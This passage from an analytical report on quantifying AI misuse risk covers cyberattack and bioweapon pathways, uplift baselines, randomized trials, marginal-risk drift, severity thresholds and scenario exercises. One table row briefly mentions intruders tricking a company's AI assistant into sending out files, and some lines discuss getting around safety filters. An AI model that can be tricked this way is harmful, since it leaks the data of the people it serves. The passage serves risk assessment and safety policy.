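Both definitions of a bottleneck depend on how finely the analyst divides the pathway. If seven stages cost the same, each takes 14 percent of the total cost, and all seven count as bottlenecks under the 10 percent rule. If the analyst splits each stage in half, every piece takes 7 percent and none counts. Likewise, a step with a 0.1 probability of success looks like a serious obstacle, but it looks much less serious when written as two steps at 0.32 each, although the combined probability is still about 0.1.

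Murray and colleagues give five rules for deciding how far to go:

- Keep splitting until an expert could estimate each step and the steps cover every way in which AI might help.
- Avoid steps whose different outcomes would send the attacker down different paths.
- Leave out steps that are useful to the attacker but not necessary.
- Leave out steps that would fail for the same reason as an earlier one, because the model would count that failure twice.
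- Stop when choosing the sub-steps would introduce more error than letting experts judge the whole.

The last rule applies most often when there is data on how frequently a step succeeds but not on how attackers manage it. Smaller steps are easier to think about and to match with a test, since most tests measure something narrow, and they show more clearly where a safeguard would help. But an expert who estimates how often a state gets into a network can draw on knowledge of every method that states use, including some that nobody has written down. If the analyst replaces that question with a list of methods, they implicitly assign zero probability to any method missing from the list.

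Suppose the list of ways into the network includes phishing, with a 0.3 chance of success, and software flaws, with a 0.2 chance, for a combined probability of 0.44. If the analyst forgot that attackers can also buy stolen passwords, and that route has a 0.2 chance of working, the true figure is 0.55 and the more detailed model's estimate is a fifth too low. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate small steps, and multiplying their estimates can then give a probability for an attack that none of them had in mind.

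*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives four tests for deciding whether to split an ATT&CK tactic into techniques. The techniques should call for different measurements of AI ability and be essential to the scenario. The analyst should have a fair idea of how the attacker proceeds, which rules out much of the detail for operations by leading states. Finally, the tactic should not already succeed nearly every time, because splitting it would then hardly change the result.

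The time experts need to make estimates is another reason to stop. The paper's model of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten quantities to estimate, each at five levels of AI ability, so every expert had to supply 50 estimates in each round. To save time, the paper left out estimates of AI's effect on any step that already succeeded at least 85 percent of the time. This is safe for one step, since AI could raise its success rate by a factor of at most 1.18. But four steps that each succeed 85 percent of the time will all succeed only 52 percent of the time, so leaving out all four could hide almost a doubling of the overall success rate.

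Splitting steps more finely does not remove the assumption that each one either succeeds or fails. An intruder may get into a network but leave traces that make a later step harder, or copy only part of the data. The paper acknowledges that its models leave out these cases.

It can also be unclear where a pathway should end. Initial access brokers, for example, are criminals who steal passwords and sell them to other groups. A broker's pathway ends when the passwords go on sale, but most of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses them. The paper modelled the broker's work in detail and made a rougher estimate of what the buyers would do. It suggests that future work could join the broker model to a ransomware model, so that the last step of one becomes the first step of the other.

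## What AI adds, and compared with what

After listing an attack's steps and bottlenecks, an analyst states what AI changes, using two fields of the threat model, uplift (what AI adds) and baseline (what it is compared with). Assessors who agree about an AI model's abilities can still disagree about its danger because they use different baselines.

### Six contributions and what they change

Splitting a year's attempts into actors and attempts per actor turns the formula for a pathway's expected harm into

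$$H = A \times n \times p \times h$$

where $A$ is the number of actors who try, $n$ the attempts each makes, $p$ the probability of success and $h$ the harm per success. AI can raise any of the four. It can also open a new pathway, or do work that used to need people.

| What AI contributes | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More people able or willing to try | Number of actors ($A$) | A fraudster who can't code takes up ransomware |
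| More attempts by each actor | Attempts per actor ($n$) | A gang that attacked ten firms a year attacks fifty |
| A better chance at a step | Probability of success ($p$) | The gang gets into networks that used to keep it out |
| More damage from each success | Harm per success ($h$) | The gang finds the backups and encrypts them too |
| A route that did not exist before | Adds a second product to the total | Intruders trick a firm's own AI assistant into sending them files |
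| Work done without a human | Mostly attempts per actor ($n$) | AI agents run fifty break-ins overnight |

Because the quantities multiply, several modest changes can combine into a large one. If AI brings in 20 percent more actors, lets each make 50 percent more attempts, and raises the chance of success from 30 to 40 percent, expected harm rises to 2.4 times its original level.

That calculation assumes that newcomers are as likely to succeed as existing actors. Suppose a hundred groups make one attempt each and succeed 10 percent of the time, which gives ten successes. AI then brings in another hundred groups, who succeed 1 percent of the time. The number of actors doubles, but successes rise only from ten to eleven. An analyst can avoid this mistake by estimating the success rate of each kind of actor separately.

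The last row of the table overlaps with the others, since an AI agent working alone still causes harm through the same four quantities. It has its own row because people's time normally limits what a group can do. Four criminals can manage only so many break-ins at once, but if they use agents, the limit is how much computing they can pay for.

### How published lists compare

Rodriguez and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team that measured bottlenecks by cost, divide AI's effects on cyberattacks into three groups. "Capability uplift" improves skills, so more actors can launch sophisticated attacks. "Throughput uplift" increases the scale and speed of attacks. The third group, novel risks from autonomous systems, includes AI agents that carry out attacks themselves. Throughput roughly corresponds to attempts per actor. Capability uplift combines the number of actors with their chance of success,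 and a trial can measure only the chance of success.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to consider whether a model could increase the scale, prevalence or frequency of malicious activity, lower its cost, or make it more effective or efficient. Cost affects harm only through the other factors. A cheaper attack does more damage if more people attempt it, if the same people attempt it more often, or if they spend the savings on a harder target. But the victim is no worse off if a spy agency saves money on an operation it would have run anyway.

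Irregular, the security company also known as Pattern Labs, supplied the hacking challenges for Rodriguez and colleagues' tests. Its *Threat Models* (2024) is a grid with a row for each level of actor, from people with no technical skill to nation states, and a final row for the AI model itself. The columns are "expertise upgrade", "scale upgrade" and the creation of tools for third parties. In the grid, the same kind of help has different effects for different actors. An expertise upgrade lets a technical non-expert run an attack from start to finish, lets a cybercrime organisation reach hardened targets, and gives a state entirely new kinds of attack.

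The column for tools is the most useful addition. One skilled person could use a model to build an automated attack program and sell it to people who have never used the model. Restricting access to the model would not stop those buyers, and an estimate of $A$ based on the model's users would leave them out. None of the three lists separates harm per success from the other effects, so an analyst relying on one of them could overlook a model that makes attacks more harmful but not more common.

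### Three rival baselines

The first possible baseline is a world without AI. Murray and colleagues first estimate every quantity in a scenario as if nobody used language models, mainly from historical frequencies and past cases. They then estimate how much the models add. They note that this works differently for scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system, because those scenarios have no version without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also uses a no-AI baseline and reports its results as multiples of that baseline. It estimates that the AI models of 2025 raised the expected yearly loss in nearly all of its nine scenarios.

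The second baseline is internet search. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends asking whether AI models pose risks beyond those society already accepts from earlier technologies, and gives search engines as an example. Most experiments use this baseline because it is easy to give one group the model and the other a browser. But a person alone with a browser may be less capable than a real attacker, who can also hire help, buy stolen tools or ask a friend. If so, the experiment will overstate the model's contribution.

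The third baseline is the AI models people can already get. The U.S. AI Safety Institute includes existing models among the alternative tools that developers should consider. Reflection AI, which releases open-weight models, uses this baseline in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially add to the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

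In a made-up example, 10 percent of attempts at a task succeed with a new model. The rate was 7 percent for past attackers, who had no AI but could pay for advice. It is 5 percent for volunteers with a search engine and 9 percent for people using last year's model. The new model therefore raises the success rate by 43 percent compared with past attackers, 100 percent compared with the volunteers, and 11 percent compared with last year's model. A developer that had promised not to raise the rate by more than 25 percent could release the new model only if the baseline were last year's model.

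Beam's test scores show the same effect. On a set of questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam scored 61 percent, the highest of 13 models. The reference score for human experts was 31 percent, so Beam looks alarming beside them. But four of the other models scored between 60 and 60.7 percent, and beside those it adds almost nothing. (The experts' score isn't a baseline in the strict sense, because it describes what specialists know and not what an attacker could do.)

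Reflection AI also ran a trial with 20 people who had no science background. They had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory project, but did no laboratory work. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi user with 56 points accounted for most of the gap. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant but still concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The low scores are somewhat reassuring, but the trial had no group with internet access alone, so it could not measure how much either model helped beyond a search engine.

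### What the trials have found

In a randomised uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. They assign people randomly because those who choose to use a model may differ in skill or effort from those who don't.

Trials on written and computer-based work have found large effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and did coding tasks with either language models or ordinary internet access. The models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. The UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts with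 AI were almost five times as likely to write workable laboratory instructions for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

Someone with a good plan may still fail to carry it out in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of novices in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic,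 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the first group and messaging for everyone, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

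Other results tended to favor the AI group. In growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a gap that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the data after the fact, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

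*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Amazon researchers in which 527 non-experts planned whole imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using either an unreleased model or a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. It is unclear whether this was a randomised trial, because the paper says that the organisers balanced the groups by experience with AI but doesn't say that they assigned people at random.

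The study is still valuable because it defines "material uplift" explicitly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had criticised thresholds that use the phrase without saying how much help counts. Gupta and colleagues require an improvement that is statistically significant and at least a tenth of the length of the grading scale. It must appear both when people write a plan with the model and when they use the model to revise a plan they wrote without it. Only the radiological plans met this definition. Yet in each of the four fields, experts rated the instruction in at least 19 percent of the model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's. A model can therefore give expert-level answers without making people's plans much better than a search engine would. Amazon added safeguards before release, and the model no longer met the definition when retested.

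In the revision half of the study, the people who revised their plans with the model had a second day to work on them, and no group had a second day without the model. Some of their improvement may have come from the extra time. Requiring improvement in first drafts as well as revisions reduces this problem, because extra time can't explain a better first draft.

### What a null result means

Active Site's result is good evidence against a very large effect. Before the results came out, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that the outcome led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. People had also disagreed widely about what novices could do without AI, and the trial supplied a baseline for one set of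 tasks.

But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that AI had no effect. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* rightly claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

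The trial also measured only one of the six contributions, the chance of success at certain steps. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so the trial gives no evidence about whether AI helps people acquire them. It also doesn't show whether AI would lead more people to try, or how much AI would help a trained biologist.

How long this result will hold depends partly on why AI helped so little. Better models would change it if the obstacle was bad advice, but might not change it much if the obstacle was manual skill, which people learn by practice. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), four researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and from RAND went through the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks, focusing on a planning step done entirely on a computer. The original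 analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right. The notebooks showed that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could work, and 12 of those succeeded.

So the success rate for the hands-on part was perhaps 41 percent, not the 21 percent implied by the original count. The higher figure may overstate novices' skill, because people who plan well may also be better at hands-on work. Still, wrong advice clearly explains part of the null result, and the reanalysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. A trial of mid-2025 models is therefore weak evidence about what current models would do.

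METR adds that trials may underestimate what people could do outside them, because participants can be slow to learn to use a model and other companies may later build tools that make it more helpful. For example, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what had gone wrong. But in the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better.

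A positive result would also need careful interpretation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. A smaller increase in risk than in laboratory success makes sense, because laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs and novices are only some of the people who might cause an outbreak.

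### Marginal risk and the problem of drift

The argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is that withholding it can prevent only the harm its release would add. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding a second one prevents little harm and denies people its benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument for open models that only reproduce abilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It adds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

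*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that if developers use existing models as the baseline, the total risk can grow exponentially. Suppose the limit is a 25 percent increase over the baseline, and each of five successive models adds 10 percent to the risk left by the one before. Every release stays well under the limit, but the total risk rises by 61 percent, since $1.1^5$ is about 1.61. Measured from the original starting point, the third release would have crossed the limit, at 33 percent. A developer could even stay under the limit on purpose by splitting one large improvement into several small releases.

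Real steps between models can be much bigger than 10 percent. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people worked on a harmless programming problem with either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. This shows how much can change between two models from the same company, though a speed-up on one programming task isn't an increase in risk.

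Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the fifth developer adds only 10 percent, and that refusing to release the fifth model would leave the other four in use. Both points are correct, but all five developers can say the same, and the next one will start from a higher baseline. The reply also depends on the earlier models staying available. A company that offers a model only through its own interface can lower the baseline by withdrawing the model or tightening its safeguards, but open weights can't be recalled. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be valuable, but argues that the release of open weights must not depend on that comparison.

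Another response is to keep marginal risk but fix the baseline at a particular date, or at a world without AI. This makes drift visible, but a sixth model no better than the fifth would then break the 25 percent limit despite adding no further risk. A world without AI is also becoming harder to observe. Hong and colleagues had to block AI on every device, including the summaries that search engines now provide, and four people in the internet group still reported using it. Defences change too, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to update their estimates when society becomes more or less vulnerable.

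*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests basing the level of scrutiny on how an open model compares with the frontier. Open models that surpass the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and monitoring after release, while those well below the frontier would need only light measures. This focuses effort on the releases most likely to add something new. It doesn't stop the baseline from drifting, because the frontier moves too, and a model well behind today's best may be ahead of anything that existed two years ago.

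The most practical answer is probably to report two numbers: how much a model adds to what is already available, and how far the total has risen since a fixed date. A developer can use the first to decide about one release, and a government can use the second to judge whether many small decisions have added up to a large risk. METR's proposal for large trials about twice a year could supply the second number, if each trial included a group without AI. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and METR says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. But METR limits the proposal to releases that developers can at least partly reverse, since a trial may find a problem months after people have started using the model.

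## The size of the harm and the conditions that bound it

The formula for expected harm includes $h$, the harm per success. Before giving $h$ a value, an analyst has to choose a unit, such as deaths, injuries or money, and decide whether the figure covers one event or a whole year. The analyst also has to set a severity floor, the level of harm below which the threat model doesn't apply. The entry for $h$ should also cover how fast the harm arrives, whether anyone can reverse it, and who bears it.

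A threat model that measures harm in the wrong unit can miss most of it. Dollars work well for the ransomware group's attack on an ordinary company, which costs the ransom and three weeks of business. If the victim is a hospital, patients may die because of delayed treatment, and a total in dollars either leaves them out or puts a price on their lives. Anterola and colleagues measure cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties, so they don't have to defend a rate for converting one into the other. Without such a rate, however, nobody can add the two totals.

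### Severity floors in use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a minimum size for "severe harm". California's *SB 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* do the same for "catastrophic risk", and both laws require large AI developers to publish how they manage such risks. New York will start enforcing its law in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that developers have no standard numerical minimum. It gives tens of billions of dollars as a guide and cites the British government's National Risk Register for comparison.

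| Source | People | Money | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Not stated |
| California | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident |
| New York | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident |
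| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" level | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds of economic damage | An event |

If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, OpenAI's floor is 40 times the states' floor for people and 200 times their floor for money. An attack that destroyed $5 billion of property would be catastrophic under both laws but not severe by OpenAI's definition. Some of this gap is reasonable, because the laws mainly require developers to publish and report information, while OpenAI uses its floor to choose the few risks that could stop it from releasing a model. OpenAI states that its other safety measures cover lesser harms.

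The floors also differ in how they treat AI's contribution to the harm. Under the state laws, a model has to "materially contribute" to the harm in one of a few listed ways, and the floor applies to the harm as a whole. If an attack would have caused $900 million in damage without AI and causes $1.2 billion with it, the total is over the floor, although the model added only $300 million. OpenAI tracks only risks that are "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.

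The words "single incident" may matter as much as the numbers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft of the California bill that set the threshold at more than 100 people but counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A gang that used a model to extort $2 million from each of a thousand companies might have met that draft's threshold with one scheme. Under the final wording, it would do so only if the thousand attacks counted as one incident, and neither law's definitions explain where one incident ends and the next begins.

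### Cyber losses and the unit problem

Most cybercrime consists of small losses that add up to a very large total. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. About $200 billion of this is money taken from individuals, another $200 billion is losses and recovery costs for businesses and institutions, and the remaining $100 billion is spending on defence. The estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property, lost business, damaged reputations and deaths.

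Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Only about 15 percent of the complaints listed an address outside the United States, and a former head of the FBI's complaint centre estimated that 10 to 12 percent of American victims report. The $16.6 billion also omits most of the cost of recovery and defence. Lukosiute and colleagues scale this figure up to the world economy and get about $630 billion a year if victims report a tenth of losses, or $70 billion if they report nine-tenths.

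Their own estimate avoids this problem by using surveys that ask a sample of people or companies whether they were victims, but it still needs some large guesses. The British survey of businesses asked only about the cost of each company's worst incident, so the researchers tripled that cost to cover the rest of the year's incidents, a multiplier they call a subjective judgement. The American survey of individuals covered six types of crime, which the calculation assumes make up 30 percent of cybercrime against individuals. Elsewhere the report puts the share at 14 percent by 2024, which would raise individuals' losses from about $200 billion to about $440 billion. The total would still be within the interval, so the estimate is useful as an order of magnitude but not as a precise baseline.

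The $500 billion and $16.6 billion figures are yearly totals, so they can't be compared directly with the legal minimum of $1 billion, which applies to a single incident. The average complaint to the FBI involved a loss of about $19,000, and a year of cybercrime could cost hundreds of billions of dollars without any one incident meeting the legal definition. Single incidents can be far larger than that average, though, and high estimates for the WannaCry ransomware reach $10 billion.

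Even a small percentage rise in cybercrime due to AI would cause large losses over a year. On the central estimate, a 20 percent rise would add $100 billion, a 2 percent rise $10 billion and a 0.2 percent rise $1 billion. Across the interval, the rise needed to add $100 billion ranges from 10 to 100 percent. Nobody could detect most such increases in the totals, because the uncertainty about the baseline is much larger than the change. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore suggest watching for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malware and changes in whom fraud operations hire.

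OpenAI's framework tracks a risk only if the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable", yet one of the dangers it lists for cyber capabilities is an increase in the volume of existing attacks. That harm would build up over months, and much of it could be repaired, so either the criterion is looser than its wording suggests or this danger doesn't meet it.

### Speed, reversibility and who pays

Speed matters because a slow harm gives people time to respond. The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers need special precautions for harms that arrive without adequate warning or that nobody can undo. A harm can have one of these properties without the other. A fraudulent bank transfer takes seconds, but the FBI can freeze or recover roughly 70 percent of the money in certain domestic cases. No one can make stolen medical records secret again, though they may circulate for years before anyone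 misuses them.

An attack often harms people other than its direct target. When criminals steal customer data from a company, much of the loss falls on customers whose details other criminals later use for fraud. A drop in total or average losses could also hide growing harm to the people least able to recover. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that large companies and rich countries account for most spending on cyber defence, so AI might protect them while exposing small businesses, hospitals and poorer countries.

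### What limits the harm

An estimate of harm also depends on the conditions of the attack, such as defences, shortages and restrictions on the model. An analyst who leaves these out describes the worst that could happen without them.

**Existing defences.** AI can help attackers exploit flaws, but it can also help defenders find and repair them. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, if anyone could use it through a public interface, would add about $68 billion a year to cyber losses, assuming defenders gain nothing from AI. About $50 billion of this comes from common crimes such as phishing and basic malware, where they believe AI defences are most mature. If defenders used AI to prevent three-quarters of that $50 billion, the total would fall to $31 billion, and if they prevented all of it, $18 billion would remain.

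**Physical materials.** Good advice on the other steps does little to help attackers who can't get the materials for a weapon. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, and information is the main barrier only in the first, planning. The later stages depend more on materials, practical skill or getting past controls such as DNA order screening. Quantity can also limit the size of the harm. A chemical weapon harms only the people the released amount can reach, but a contagious disease can spread far beyond the people first exposed.

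**Time horizon.** If the chance of disaster stays at 1 percent a year, the chance over a decade is almost 10 percent. The period a threat model covers also determines which harms the analyst sees. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, hackers working for the Chinese state kept their access to some American networks for up to five years before anyone discovered it. An analyst who considered only one year might have recorded no loss.

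**Release condition.** Anterola and colleagues scale the harm against public access through an interface, which counts as 1. For each release condition and type of attack, they calculate the multiplier $s$ as

$$s = (A \times C \times T \times D) + L$$

where $A$ is attackers' access to the model, $C$ the share of its capability that they can still use, $T$ how much they can do with it, $D$ the chance that nobody detects them, and $L$ leakage. Suppose a fifth of a certain kind of attacker get through a developer's vetting, safeguards leave them half of the model's useful ability, and monitoring misses half of them. With no other limits and no leakage, the multiplier is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05.

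| Release condition | Multiplier, least skilled attackers | Multiplier, most capable states | Added cyber harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | $136 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | 1 | $68 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 | 0.09 | $0.3 billion |
| Inside the company only | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

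The multipliers are guesses, and some are more plausible than others. Vetting probably stops amateurs more often than states, which can set up front companies. But in the table, safety filters also work better against states than against amateurs, although one might expect skilled attackers to be better at getting around them. The multiplier for open weights doesn't account for how long people use a model. If people use open weights for five years, while a developer withdraws a model with a public interface after one, the total harm could be ten times as high instead of twice as high, although better defences would reduce the difference.

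The calculation is more useful for finding how much exposure is acceptable under a given limit on harm. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. An auditor could then check how often the vetting lets in the wrong people and how often users bypass the filters. The 1.5 percent target depends on the $500 billion baseline, so it could be several times higher or lower.

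### Rare catastrophes and frequent losses

Two threats can have similar expected harm even if their attacks differ greatly in frequency and size. To build up their baseline, Anterola and colleagues assume two million successful attacks a year with common malware, at $20,000 each ($40 billion in total), and 70 through software suppliers, at $500 million each ($35 billion in total). They chose these figures to fit the baseline's overall total of $500 billion, and the figures for the largest attacks look too high. The baseline includes slightly more than one national-scale attack a year costing $10 billion, which would mean a loss on the scale of the highest estimates for WannaCry nearly every year.

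The difference is greater for harms that have never happened. A thousand attacks a year that cost $10 million each have an expected annual cost of $10 billion. A single attack that would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year has the same expected cost. Insurers can spread the cost of the thousand attacks among many customers, but a trillion-dollar loss could ruin the insurers as well.

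People can also learn from frequent attacks. If a new model makes them more common, banks and security companies may notice within months, and the developer can tighten its safeguards. People can't learn from the rare attack in this way. Even if the 1 percent estimate is correct, there is a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without one, so a decade without an attack would barely help to tell an annual risk of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent. Past attacks may also be a poor guide to how large the rare attack would be. In a July 2026 report on the US power grid, listed under GovAI's *Threat Modeling* research, Matthew van der Merwe finds that a catastrophic attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about ten thousand times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

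The two kinds of harm also need different safeguards. A filter that blocks 99 percent of harmful requests would greatly reduce fraud, which depends on volume. It would protect much less against someone planning a single attack, who may need only one answer and can keep asking. For the rare catastrophe, developers therefore have more reason to restrict access before release, and governments have more reason to prepare for a successful attack.

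This is a good argument for giving rare catastrophes extra weight, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that they can belong in a safety framework despite being unlikely. It also warns developers against too much speculation, since a large enough imagined loss can make almost any risk look important, however improbable. Giving catastrophes extra weight also doesn't justify ignoring smaller incidents. Lukosiute and colleagues argue that company frameworks may overlook harm spread over many incidents, even when the yearly total is larger than the harm from any single attack on record.

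An analyst can estimate the average loss and the chance of a very large loss separately. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, do this for worms, malicious programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. They conclude that worms would plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra damage a year if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the most powerful kind of exploit. They also asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters how likely it is that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 if that ability were widely available.

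## Threat models written as narrative scenarios

The simplest way to write a threat model is as a story. A narrative scenario follows one actor who attacks one target by one method, and describes what happens in order, up to the final harm. This invented example is about a criminal group that extorts a mid-sized company with help from AI:

> Four people who have run small online frauds together decide to extort a furniture maker with 300 employees. They pick it because its published accounts show that it can pay. One of them opens an account with a public AI model under a false name. The model writes an email in the style of one of the company's suppliers, and a clerk opens its attachment. Over the next nine days, the model helps the group find the machines that hold the order book and the backups. They encrypt both on a Friday night and demand $400,000. The company pays after 11 days and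 needs another 10 to get back to normal.

| Field | What the story provides |
|---|---|
| Actor | Four people with experience of fraud |
| Intent | Money, from a company that can pay |
| Resources | Partly open: no budget or level of coding skill |
| Pathway | Choose a target, get in, explore, encrypt, demand (but not launder the money) |
| Bottleneck | Open: every step works, so none looks hard |
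| Baseline | Open |
| Uplift | Open: the model helps twice, but the story doesn't show how much |
| Size of harm | $400,000 and three weeks of disruption |
| Release condition | Partly open: a public model, with unknown safeguards |

The open rows are the ones an assessor most needs to judge the AI model. The author could fill some of them by rewriting the story so that the group has no AI model. If the group still gets in with a stolen password, the AI model made little difference. If they give up after a month, the author has to explain what stopped them, and that obstacle is the bottleneck. Neither version would show how many such groups exist or how often they fail, which would take a quantitative model to estimate.

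### Where the stories come from

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to begin with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. Developers can identify these by studying past attacks, surveying experts, or holding workshops for AI researchers and security specialists. They then write a detailed scenario that specifies the actor, the flaws and techniques the actor uses, the stages of the attack, and the estimated damage.

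The Forum suggests two historical cases, the Morris worm and NotPetya. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and overloaded thousands of computers. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, which then spread to companies around the world. The damage went well beyond Morris's stated aim in the first case and the hackers' main target in the second. An analyst inventing a scenario from nothing might not have considered that possibility. But the attackers had no AI models, so the analyst still has to work out where a model would have helped. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) also warns that uncertainties about AI limit how useful historical analogies can be.

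In a tabletop exercise, the organisers reveal a story in stages and the participants decide how to respond. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. At first the officials could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer. The organisers then changed the release condition by introducing an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the officials lost that leverage.

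*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate story, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, presented to 14 senior leaders and experts at the Munich Security Conference. An extremist group called KILL-9, in the invented country of Ankovia, uses AI tools for biology to engineer a virus. The group includes trained virologists, poses as a biotechnology startup to buy supplies, and expects to survive the pandemic on a self-sufficient rural compound. By August 2027 in the story, the pandemic has caused 856,763,136 cases and 60,206,021 deaths.

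The report calls this scenario plausible, but the exercise did not test whether it could happen, because participants had to take the attack as given. KILL-9 already had virologists, and although investigators find that it used AI tools, they do not establish how far it would have got without them. The casualty figures come from an epidemiological model, but they are given to the last person, which makes them look like measurements. "About 60 million deaths" would have been just as informative.

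Exercises are better at revealing what people disagree about. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The participants' recommendations depended on a few judgments, including whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. Playing through the scenario couldn't settle that disagreement, which is about uplift.

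An AI system can also play the attacker. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a July 2026 exercise, members of Congress played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. This should make its choices realistic, though an agent trained on past operations may be less likely to try something new.

### Adding structure

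Some analysts describe a risk in standard terms before they write a scenario about it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Entry for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate misuse or accident | Intentional |
| Competency | A model that succeeds at something harmful, or one that fails at something useful | Competent |
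| Entity | Whether humans, AI or both cause the harm | Variable |
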